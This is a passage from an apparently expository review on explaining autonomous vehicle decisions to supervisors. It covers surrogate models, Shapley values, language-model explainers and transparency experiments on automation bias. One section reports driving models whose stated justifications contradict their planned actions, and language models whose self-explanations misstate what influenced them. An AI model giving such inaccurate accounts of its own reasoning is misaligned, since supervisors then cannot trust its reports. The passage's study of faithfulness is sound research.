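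The learned tree is a surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate a complex system's choices so that they can be explained. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on SeeByte's autonomy software in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*. They ran ten simulated missions of about 22 minutes each and collected 5,056 snapshots. Each snapshot recorded five features: whether a plan was ready, the current objective, the type of progress on it, whether the objective had changed, and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. The surrogate had to predict which of six behaviours was active: waiting, transit, surveying, holding position, transit on a new route, or avoiding an obstacle.

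A decision tree recognised the vehicle's behaviour correctly 89.8 per cent of the time. The researchers chose it over a small neural network, which was about as accurate, at 89.9 per cent, but much harder to inspect. The tree's average success rate across behaviours was lower, at 85 per cent, which suggests that it was worse at recognising rare behaviours, the ones supervisors are most likely to ask about.

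To get from a prediction to a reason, the program needs to know which features mattered. With a small tree, anyone can read off the conditions along the branch. For models that people can't read, Gavriilidis and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Suppose a different surrogate estimates the probability that an AUV is coming up for a GPS fix, using two features:

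| Information given to the model | Probability of a GPS fix |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 10% |
| A survey is about to start | 40% |
| The last fix was 30 minutes ago | 30% |
| Both | 90% |

If the model receives the survey information first, that information adds 30 percentage points to the output, and the time since the last fix then adds 50. In the opposite order, the time adds 20 points and the survey information adds 60. The Shapley value of each input is its average contribution over both orders, which is 45 points for the survey information and 35 for the time. These add up to the full 80-point rise from 10 to 90 per cent.

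With five features there are 120 possible orders. In general, the Shapley value of feature *i* among *n* features is the sum, over every set *S* of the other features, of

[|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where |*S*| is the number of features in the set and *v* is the model's output when it has only the features in brackets. The program then passes the behaviour and its most important features to a sentence generator, which might report that the vessel has changed its route because of an obstacle.

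Gavriilidis and colleagues then tried the surrogate on two uncrewed surface vessels on the Charles River in Boston. The surrogate was right on 99 per cent of 1,331 snapshots. The trial left out holding position, one of the behaviours the surrogate had confused with others in simulation, so the result doesn't show that real missions are easier to explain than simulated ones. The trial also didn't test the method with the sparse messages of a submerged AUV, because the vessels stayed on the surface.

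The few remaining errors all confused surveying with transit, because the recorded type of progress didn't fully capture the change between them. Such errors can have little effect on overall accuracy. If a vessel surveys for 20 minutes and the surrogate is wrong for the first 12 seconds, the surrogate is 99 per cent accurate, but it is wrong just when the vessel changes behaviour and the supervisor may want to know why.

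### A reason for something the vessel was not doing

A false explanation arose in one of the simulated missions. The vehicle moved from the launch point toward its survey area, went around an obstacle and began the survey. The surrogate predicted its behaviour correctly until the survey began. At that point, the type of progress in the vehicle's data did not yet match the new behaviour, and the surrogate made a wrong prediction. The sentence generator then produced a normal explanation for something the vehicle was not doing. In the next snapshot that the researchers describe, the type of progress had a value found only in surveys, and the prediction was right again.

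The reason was doubtful as well. The decision tree had used the type of progress, the current objective and whether the objective was the same. The Shapley values gave all the credit to the current objective, but Gavriilidis and colleagues trace the mistake to the type of progress, so someone using the Shapley values to diagnose it would have looked at the wrong feature.

A surrogate can predict a vehicle's actions correctly and still give the wrong cause. Suppose an AUV surfaces for a GPS fix every 30 minutes regardless of the survey schedule, but in the training missions the fixes always happen to coincide with the start of a survey. A surrogate that has information about surveys but not about the time since the last fix will predict every fix in those missions correctly, but wrongly attribute each one to the start of a survey. If the supervisor relies on that explanation and postpones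 a survey to keep the AUV from surfacing near ships, it will surface anyway.

Adding the time since the last fix to the surrogate's data might not help. The two features always change together in these missions, so either one predicts the fixes perfectly, and the tree may use the wrong one. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that their own data lacked an internal state of the vehicle, which would explain several of the confusions.

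This matters most for "what if" questions, which the 2023 framework also includes. Changing a feature in the surrogate's input gives a new prediction, but the vehicle itself may behave differently. A better test is to run the vehicle's software in a simulator, change only one condition and see whether the behaviour changes. This requires a copy of the software and a realistic simulator, but not an understanding of how the software works.

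*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) also criticizes Shapley values and similar methods for explaining one output at a time, even though a robot's decisions depend on one another. An AUV may be going around an obstacle only because it took a different route ten minutes earlier to save its battery. An explanation that cites the obstacle is correct for the latest turn, but it leaves out the earlier choice of route, which the supervisor would most want to reconsider.

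### Explaining the plan before launch

Some "what if" questions are easier to answer before the dive, when the link is good and there is time to compare plans. Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots*, describe a tool they are developing for this purpose. A "task-bot" helps the operator specify the mission, and the tool then generates a plan, explains it and lets the operator explore alternatives. Because the tool contains the planner, it could answer questions about alternatives by making new plans, without relying on an imitation of the planner. Their example walkthrough shows how the tool would work, but not whether it helps operators understand their missions better.

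People and planners may also describe a mission in different terms. A planner might represent it as a list of waypoints and durations, while the operator wants to know why the vehicle does the northern half last. Munafo (2025), in *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots*, reports a way to automatically add such concepts of space and time to the planner's model. In a qualitative study with AUV scenarios, both the users' questions and the replies could use the added concepts. The expert's decision tree avoids this problem because it starts with the terms people use, but those terms may not match what the software computes.

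### Language models as explainers

Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, trained language models to answer "why", "why not" and "what if" questions about marine vehicles. They recorded simulated missions and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write explanations from the vehicles' states. They trained three smaller models on the resulting 8,051 examples. The best scored about 98 per cent on a measure of whether details in the text, such as speed and heading, matched the recorded state.

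This measure would catch a sentence that calls a fast vessel slow, but it doesn't check whether the reason given after "because" is true. GPT-3.5 wrote the training examples from the recorded states and a set of instructions, so the smaller models also learned any wrong guesses it made about the vehicle's logic.

In a test of situation awareness, 21 people, most of them familiar with autonomous vehicles, watched videos of simulated missions and answered questions that each had three options, so guessing would score 33 per cent on average.

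| Type of explanation | All questions | The vehicle's internal state | Positions and surroundings | The vehicle's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why" | 76.2% | 68.2% | 46.7% | 100% |
| "Why not" | 69.8% | 36.4% | 77.8% | 76.5% |
| "What if" | 59.7% | 55.6% | 76.9% | 54.8% |

Gavriilidis and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's perception of events, because people answered more accurately than chance with all three types. But people could also have learned a great deal from the videos alone, and nobody watched them without explanations. The comparison between types is uncertain too. Each type's percentage is based on only 62 or 63 answers, and "why" explanations led to four more correct answers than "why not" explanations. Participants also got the "why" explanations automatically, as captions, but had to select questions to get the others. The pattern across columns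 is plausible, since a "why" explanation directly answers a question about a decision, but each column is based on even fewer answers.

In a second test, participants chose the explanation that best conveyed the vehicle's state. They chose templates written by experts 70 per cent of the time and the language model's text 15 per cent of the time. In most of the remaining cases, they liked both equally. Templates had an advantage because each choice offered two of them and only one text from the model. Even so, when participants chose a single explanation, they picked the model's text about 18 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Gavriilidis (2025) draws this work together in a doctoral thesis, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, and concludes that both surrogates and language models approximated the autonomy satisfactorily. This conclusion concerns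 how well they imitate the autonomy, not whether they give the vehicle's real reasons for acting.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, trained a decision tree as a surrogate to imitate a simulated rescue robot that cleared rubble from rooms. They then gave a language model the branch of the tree that applied to the robot's current situation and asked it to explain the robot's action from that branch. One version of the robot cleared rubble as soon as it found any, and another explored every room first.

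Some moves fit either strategy. When the robot made such a move while exploring first, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 90 per cent of cases with the branch of the tree and in none without it, even when it had examples of the robot's past behaviour. Without the branch, it assumed that a rescue robot would clear rubble immediately. A language model could similarly assume that an AUV is rising to get a GPS fix, since that is the usual reason. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but if two strategies produce the same data, even a better model can't tell them apart without more information.

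Zhang and colleagues also asked 29 people to predict the robot's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were four times higher with the combined method's explanations than with none, and these explanations worked about as well as ones written by an expert. This is stronger evidence than ratings of understanding, because predictions can be checked against what the robot does. However, participants could not reliably identify invented facts in the explanations. In interviews, some said they had preferred an explanation even though they knew it didn't fit the robot's strategy, because it could have been true of another robot. Supervisors therefore can't be relied on to notice or reject false explanations.

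A language model can also test a cause before naming it, as in the simulator test described above. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that does this for simulated cars. In one example, a car moves left after a second car cuts in front of it. When the language model removes the second car from the simulation, the first stays in its lane. A third car turns out to have had no influence. The model then gives the car that cut in as the reason.

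Across ten driving scenarios, AXIS raised the rated correctness of explanations for all five language models tested, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. These gains are probably overstated, because AXIS produced an explanation after each round of simulation and the researchers reported the one with the best combined scores for correctness and preference. Another language model also did all the rating, with no human participants. AXIS did badly when a car was hidden from view or drove irrationally, because the models treated every driver as following the rules and never tested other possibilities. The equivalent for an AUV would be a fault that the model never simulates.

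### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the behaviour. A robot's explanation may be unfaithful even when the same language model writes it and chooses the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) tested this with driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and then output a path. When the researchers edited a cyclist into one scene, a model wrote that it should slow down and then planned to speed up. Another wrote that it would yield, but steered without slowing.

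Foutter and colleagues checked each explanation in five ways, including whether the description matched the scene and whether the path matched the justification. On about 20,000 driving scenarios from Germany, a model trained only to plan accurate paths passed all five checks 43 per cent of the time. Adding a reward for consistency raised this to 61 per cent, while the error in the planned path grew by about 4 per cent. Google's Gemini was used both to judge consistency and to produce the training data for the reward, so the model may partly have learned to give explanations that Gemini accepts.

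Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent explanation can still be unfaithful. A model could compute its path first and then generate a justification that fits. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change the stated decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" and see whether the path turns right. Without such a test, consistency checks can reveal some false explanations but can't prove that the rest are true.

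Research on language models that explain their own answers has produced mixed results. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, compares the factors that a model's explanation implies were important with those that change its answer when altered. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of themselves help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, which is the paper's criterion for faithfulness. These findings are compatible, because an explanation can leave out an influence and still improve predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is weak evidence of whether its explanations are faithful.

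A supervisor could apply the prediction test during a dive. If the AUV spiralled up because it takes a GPS fix at the start of every survey, it should spiral up again before the next one. If it starts the next survey without a fix, or comes up in the middle of one, the explanation was wrong or incomplete. A correct prediction supports the explanation only if the other possible reasons would have led to different behaviour. For example, a vehicle that takes a fix every 30 minutes would pass the same test if its surveys were 30 minutes apart.

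## Experiments on accepting or rejecting advice about uncrewed vehicles

An accurate explanation is most useful to a supervisor if it improves decisions about when to overrule the machine. Over the past decade, defence researchers in the United States and Australia have tested this with programs that recommend which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. The programs are designed to be wrong on some missions, so the researchers can count how often people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Seeing a program's reasoning usually helped people follow good advice, but in many of the experiments it did not help them reject more of the bad advice.

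### Three levels of transparency

Many of the displays follow a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed at the US Army Research Laboratory. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model applies to any "agent", meaning a robot or program that acts with some independence. It borrows the structure of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, whereas the SAT levels describe what a display shows. An AUV that is using more battery than planned might report:

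| SAT level | What the display shows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | Ending the survey after line 16 of 20 |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Each line uses 4 per cent of the charge instead of 3, and 25 per cent must remain |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chances of success and uncertainty | Charge after line 16 will be about 26 per cent, but could be 23 to 29 |

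The supervisor learns from level 1 that four lines will be missing. Level 2 adds the reason, which is an explanation in the sense used so far, although it counts as transparency in the model. Level 3 shows that the charge may fall below the limit during line 16, so the supervisor might prefer to stop after line 15.

In Endsley's theory, each level of situation awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues don't require the levels of a display to do so. They suggest that when time is short, showing the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough, without the reasoning. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, reported that nobody had yet tested this suggestion.

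Chen and colleagues also did not expect transparency to always increase trust. If a display shows that a program is unreliable, people should trust the program less. A good display leads people to accept accurate advice and reject inaccurate advice, so higher trust ratings alone don't show that a display works.

### A choice between two plans

In a typical experiment, the participant sees several vehicles on a map and receives a mission, such as searching an area. A program recommends Plan A and offers Plan B as the alternative. The participant must pick one, and Plan B is right whenever Plan A is wrong.

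*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) describes an early experiment of this kind. ("UxV" stands for an uncrewed vehicle of any type.) Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. The simplest display showed only the plan. A fuller one added the program's reasoning about factors such as speed and coverage, in text and in a diagram whose wedges varied in size and colour. The fullest also marked uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

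The program was wrong on three missions in each block, because of outside information such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report. Participants received four messages before each mission, two of them relevant, so they could know something that made Plan A a bad choice. Bhaskara reports these results, with the top row worked out from the gains given in the review:

| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
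|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right on 62.5 per cent of missions. Participants were right on about 68 per cent with the simplest display and 86 per cent with the fullest, and they took no longer to decide and reported no more workload with the fullest display. Seeing the program's reasoning helped them both accept good advice and reject bad advice, while statements of uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad advice. Bhaskara concludes that these statements encouraged participants to question the program.

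These results are unusually good, perhaps partly because of the type of error. The reasoning on the display was always accurate, so participants could see what the program had considered and notice what it had missed. An AUV's supervisor is in a similar position when the vehicle plans to surface where a ship has just arrived. The supervisor's position is quite different when the vehicle's own measurements are wrong, because the displayed reasoning will be wrong too.

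### Measuring judgement separately from agreement

A person who accepts everything will follow all the good advice and catch none of the bad, so neither rate is enough by itself. Researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to agree. It starts with two rates:

- The hit rate, *H*, is the share of correct advice that the person accepts.
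- The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts.

The share of wrong advice that the person rejects, called the correct rejection rate, is 1 − *F*. The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the person some impression of how good it is. These impressions vary along a bell curve for good advice and along another, lower down the scale, for bad advice. The person accepts any recommendation that seems better than a certain cut-off. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and bias, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

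*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d*′ of zero means the person accepts bad advice as often as good. A negative *c* means the person tends to agree with the advice.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a new display changes a supervisor's rates as follows:

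| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| *F* | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *z*(*H*) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| *z*(*F*) | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| *d*′ | 1.09 | 1.59 |
| *c* | −0.29 | −0.49 |

The supervisor now tells good advice from bad more accurately and also accepts advice more readily. Almost all the improvement comes from accepting more good advice, since the share of bad advice accepted has fallen by only two percentage points. Reporting that "transparency raised sensitivity by 45 per cent" would be true, but it would mislead anyone who wanted the display to help the supervisor catch dangerous errors.

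### The 2024 experiment on transparency and confidence

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a very similar result from a much larger experiment. The 131 participants, all students at the University of Western Australia, each completed 200 missions. On every mission they had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles, which differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The mission gave each of these factors a weight, and conditions along a vehicle's path could change its scores. A program called the Recommender advised participants which vehicle to choose, and its advice was wrong 25 per cent of the time.

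Suppose, for example, that travel time has 80 per cent of the weight. Vehicle 1 would take 20 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 24, but the map shows rain on vehicle 1's path that adds 6 minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. If the Recommender leaves the rain out of its calculation, it recommends vehicle 1. The low-transparency display shows the participant this advice and the weight the Recommender gave to each capability. The high-transparency display also shows the calculation as bar graphs. Vehicle 1's bar stands at 20 with no rain symbol above it, so a participant who compares the graph with the map can find the mistake.

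Each participant did 100 missions with each display. About half of them also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its advice, and knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. The average results were:

| Measure | Low transparency, no confidence label | High transparency, no confidence label | Low transparency, with label | High transparency, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
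| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, *d*′ | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 | 4.48 | 4.17 |

High transparency improved accuracy and speed and lowered workload. Participants rated the program as more trustworthy and usable. Only their rejection of bad advice did not change. With either display, they accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though the high-transparency display contained the evidence against those recommendations.

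Without confidence labels, participants chose the right vehicle on about 82 per cent of missions with low transparency and 86.5 per cent with high transparency. The same group had chosen correctly on 84 per cent of practice missions without advice. The comparison is rough, because there were only 20 practice missions and participants were still learning, but it suggests that a program that is right 75 per cent of the time helps little unless people can see how it reached its advice.

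The greater readiness to agree was not necessarily a mistake. If *p* is the share of advice that is correct, and accepting bad advice is *k* times as costly as rejecting good advice, the bias with the lowest average cost is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)*k* / *p*] / *d*′.

When 75 per cent of the advice is right and both mistakes are equally serious, the ideal bias is −0.61 for a sensitivity of 1.79 and −0.50 for 2.18. Participants without the labels averaged −0.23 and −0.40. To get the most missions right, they should have agreed more readily, and the high-transparency display brought them closer to the ideal. But if accepting bad advice were three times as serious as rejecting good advice, the ideal bias would be zero and the display would have moved them further from it. Whether extra agreement is harmful therefore depends on how reliable the program is and how serious each mistake is.

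### Why the confidence labels made no overall difference

Participants clearly used the confidence labels. They accepted more advice, and decided faster, when the program was "highly" confident. Averaged over both displays, the group with labels behaved as follows:

| Label | Advice that was correct | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Sensitivity, *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 87% | 74% | 1.87 |
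| Highly confident | 90% | 91% | 64% | 1.80 |

The labels changed how readily people agreed with advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. Each label appeared on half the missions, so the extra caution and the extra agreement roughly cancelled out. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had hoped that a low-confidence label would prompt people to study the high-transparency display more closely, but found no sign that it did.

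Accepting every recommendation on missions labelled highly confident would also have raised participants' overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. They were right on about 88 per cent of those missions, and would have been right on 90 per cent if they had always accepted the advice.

Confidence information has helped in other conditions. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter in which a program advised pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. Pilots who could see the program's current confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But the program was right 89 per cent of the time when its confidence was high and only 25 per cent when it was low, so rejecting all low-confidence advice was a good rule, and some pilots followed it. Such a simple rule would not work for advice that is right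 60 per cent of the time, which still needs checking.

The labels in both studies accurately reported the program's confidence. The more dangerous case for a supervisor is wrong advice given with high confidence, which participants in the 2024 experiment were worst at catching. An AUV whose software doesn't detect a failing sensor would probably report high confidence. The confidence labels that MIRIAM attaches to its explanations could mislead a supervisor in the same way.

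### Experiments in which transparency did not help

Other experiments with similar tasks have had worse results. *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (2021), by Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues, found that greater transparency increased automation bias. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, participants rejected less of the bad advice and their sensitivity fell. The fall in sensitivity is worse than a greater readiness to agree, because it means participants became less able to tell good advice from bad.

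A richer display may cause automation bias by repeating the recommendation in more convincing forms. In the 2024 experiment, the high-transparency display labelled one vehicle "better" on each capability and put a green border around its bar. If the program had miscalculated, the labels and borders could be wrong too. A participant who glanced at them without checking the numbers got more encouragement to agree but no independent evidence. This could explain why the same kind of display helps some people and misleads others, depending on whether they check it, though the experiments did not track where participants looked.

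Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, measured checking more directly. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator, but lost some money each time they used it. With greater transparency they checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit because it saved time. That is fair when the display is reliable, but a supervisor who stops checking is less likely to notice when the display is wrong. When a mistake would cost them more, participants checked more often and rejected more of the bad advice.

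The amount of information also matters. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while a program suggested route changes. When participants had information only about their current route, seeing the program's reasons made them less complacent, but adding a detail that created ambiguity made them more complacent again. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route, and the program's reasons made little difference.

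According to Bhaskara, the extra detail in earlier papers on the convoy task was the age of the program's information, for example that a report of dense fog was an hour old. Participants accepted the fewest suggestions they should have rejected when they saw only the reason for each suggestion. When they also saw the age of the information, they did not do significantly better than participants who saw no reason.

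Bhaskara found only one study up to 2017 that had measured situation awareness. In it, Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) used freeze probes with people monitoring a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Displays that added predicted outcomes to the robot's reasoning led to better comprehension and projection than displays with the reasoning alone. When the display also showed uncertainty, the scores did not differ reliably from those in any other condition. Bhaskara takes this as a sign that too much information can be harmful, but adding uncertainty did not reliably lower the scores. The probes also asked about the robot's reasoning and predictions, which some of the displays stated outright, so better scores may partly show that participants had read the screen.

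### What the pooled results add

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite three reviews as evidence that greater transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without requiring more time or effort. One is a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens. A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies, which can help when individual experiments disagree.

This makes it unlikely that the successful experiments were flukes. But a designer can't tell from an average over different tasks and displays whether a particular display will help, and Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues' result shows that some do harm. Accuracy also counts both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, so if a display improves only the first, average accuracy still rises, as it did in 2024.

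*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) also pools the Western Australian researchers' own experiments. In the pooled data, high transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. Because these experiments used much the same task and display, the pooled result is stronger evidence about that task than about supervision in general.

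### Attempts to make people check more carefully

If people accept bad advice because they don't examine the display closely, designers could try to make them look more closely. The Western Australian group and others have tried letting people choose when to see more information, warning them when their trust seems wrong, and removing the recommendation.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues expected people to study information more carefully if they had asked for it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants chose between low and high transparency on some missions and had no choice on others. The program was right 80 per cent of the time. Participants could choose high transparency without penalty, but did so on only 39 per cent of missions in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other. Between a sixth and a quarter of them never chose it.

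In the first experiment, participants sensibly asked for more information on missions they found harder. They rated each mission's difficulty before choosing, and the missions on which they wanted more information averaged 5.5 out of 10, against 3.9 for the rest. But they did not ask for it significantly more often when a mistake carried a larger penalty, and being able to choose raised their workload without making them more accurate. The experiments were not an ideal test, because high transparency did not improve accuracy even when everyone had to use it. In the first experiment, participants had six seconds to study each mission before seeing any advice, and the two displays alternated unpredictably. Either feature may have weakened the effect of transparency, but the second experiment removed both and accuracy still did not improve.

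Letting supervisors request information as needed is attractive on a slow acoustic link, because the vehicle doesn't have to send reasons they haven't asked for. But as at level 8 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer reports only if asked, this helps only supervisors who already suspect a problem.

In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received feedback about their trust. If their trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback didn't make them more accurate, while high transparency had its usual benefits. General advice to be careful may not help because it doesn't identify which part of the display is wrong.

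In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues asked whether people would do better with the program's calculations but no recommendation. Their 142 students each did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no calculations, another saw the program's final scores, and a third also saw how the program had reached those scores. After each mission, the last two groups had to say whether the information had been accurate.

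Participants chose the right vehicle on 89 per cent of missions with recommendations and 85 per cent without. They were slightly better at judging whether the information was accurate when they had no recommendations (94 per cent against 93). They may have examined it a little more closely, but this did not make up for the missing advice. Having to judge the information on every mission probably made everyone more attentive than usual, which would reduce any difference between the two conditions.

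Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the extra information improved choices only when a recommendation came with it, but their evidence is weak. Although the information reliably improved accuracy only in missions with recommendations, the difference between its effects with and without recommendations could easily have arisen by chance.

The fullest display was easier to use than the intermediate one. Participants who saw how the program had calculated its scores made correct decisions in 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 19.9 for those who saw only the scores, and they reported less workload. They could compare symbols on the graph with symbols on the map instead of redoing the calculation. Similarly, an AUV's estimate of "26 per cent left after line 16" would be easier to check if the display also showed the current charge and the consumption per line.

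### From two-hour experiments to long dives

Most of these participants were students with less than an hour of training. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft acknowledge that experts probably have different skills and motivation, but they cite studies with experts in more realistic tasks, including one with ship navigators, that generally found better performance with transparency. The students' inexperience is therefore a less serious reason for doubt than the experiments' differences from an AUV dive in pace, failure rate and data quality.

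In the 2024 experiment, participants made a decision about every 11 seconds and learned after each one whether the advice had been right. An AUV's supervisor may go for hours without making a decision and may never learn whether an accepted plan was the best one. Participants in the experiments were also told exactly when to decide. Chen and colleagues distinguish following wrong advice from failing to notice a problem because the automation raised no alarm. The experiments with two plans test only whether people follow wrong advice. Failing to notice a problem may be more common on a long, quiet dive, because attention fades.

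Failures on a real vehicle should also be much rarer. Suppose an AUV's advice is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the supervisor accepts 91 per cent of the good advice and rejects 73 per cent of the bad, as participants with the high-transparency display did. Among 1,000 recommendations, the supervisor would reject about 7 of the 10 bad ones and 89 of the 990 good ones. After so many needless rejections, most people would start accepting more of the vehicle's advice.

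The participants would be right to lean towards accepting advice if accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice were equally harmful. With their average sensitivity of about 2.15, the formula for the best bias gives −2.1, at which a supervisor would catch only one wrong recommendation in seven. If accepting bad advice were 100 times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the best bias would be close to zero. The supervisor would then catch 86 per cent of the bad advice but also reject 14 per cent of the good. A supervisor should therefore accept a suggestion to skip a survey line fairly readily, but be much more sceptical of a suggestion to continue under an ice shelf.

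Experimental evidence also suggests that transparency is less helpful for catching errors when they are rare. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the program advising them would be. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, high transparency helped participants reject wrong advice from the less reliable program, but did not stop them from accepting wrong advice from the more reliable one. Participants may not have examined the display closely enough when they expected the advice to be right.

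In the two-plan laboratory task, a participant who rejects bad advice automatically chooses the right plan. Overruling an AUV is harder, because a supervisor who rejects advice to surface still has to decide whether the vehicle should hold position, return to its last waypoint or carry on. Chen and colleagues list the possibility that a person correctly distrusts the advice but replaces it with something that is also wrong. The accuracy figures from the two-plan task do not include such errors.

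Stale or faulty data may limit the benefits of transparency most. The laboratory map is complete and up to date, and participants find the program's mistakes by comparing its calculations with the map. A supervisor on a ship often has only the data the vehicle has reported. If the AUV's speed sensor gives wrong readings, a transparent display will show a correct calculation from those readings, and the supervisor can detect the error only by checking an independent source, such as the ship's acoustic fix.

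The convoy experiments also raise a problem for displays that show how old a report is, because the age alone doesn't show what may have changed since. A display that read "Battery 61 per cent, ten minutes ago, probably about 60 now" would leave the supervisor less to work out than one that gave only the figure and its age. These experiments didn't test whether such wording prevents the complacency that Wright and colleagues found.

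A test in which the advice was rarely wrong would take a lot of participants' time. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft made a quarter of the advice wrong partly to get enough data, which gave them 25 wrong recommendations per person with each display. If 48 professionals each supervised a simulated four-hour dive with one wrong recommendation, the test would take 192 hours of their time. If 73 per cent of them rejected that recommendation, the 95 per cent confidence interval would still run from roughly 60 to 85 per cent.

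## Supervising collision avoidance on autonomous ships

An autonomous ship can send its supervisor radar images, live video and the positions of nearby traffic, which an AUV can't do from the seabed. But the supervisor may have only minutes to act on this information, because the other ships are moving too. Researchers generally expect a navigator, on the bridge or in a control centre ashore, to oversee the software that avoids collisions. When the software detects a risk of collision, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the navigator either approves it or takes over the ship.

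This resembles the laboratory choice between two plans, except that rejecting the proposal doesn't give the navigator a better one. The navigator also has to judge the manoeuvre against the international collision regulations (COLREGs), which determine which ship must give way and which must stand on (keep its course and speed). Some of their terms, such as "safe distance", have no standard numerical definition, as Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) point out in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. Programmers have to choose the numbers, and a navigator who knows the rules well may disagree with their choices.

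### Four stages as layers of a display

In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the ten levels of automation and divided an automated system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. On an ordinary ship, radar that tracks other vessels and calculates how closely they will pass automates much of the first two stages, but the navigator chooses the manoeuvre.

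Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at DNV, a company that sets technical standards for ships, found a second use for the model. As van de Merwe (2023) explains in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, the stages can also help designers decide which information the system should disclose to its supervisor. Applied to collision avoidance, they give the following layers:

| Stage | On an autonomous ship | What the supervisor can see |
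|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Detected objects | Every ship or object detected, its type, and the state of the sensors |
| Information analysis | Risk picture | Which ships are dangerous, the kind of encounter, and the room to manoeuvre |
| Decision selection | Planned action | The planned track and speed, and whether the ship will give way |
| Action implementation | Execution | The current course and speed |

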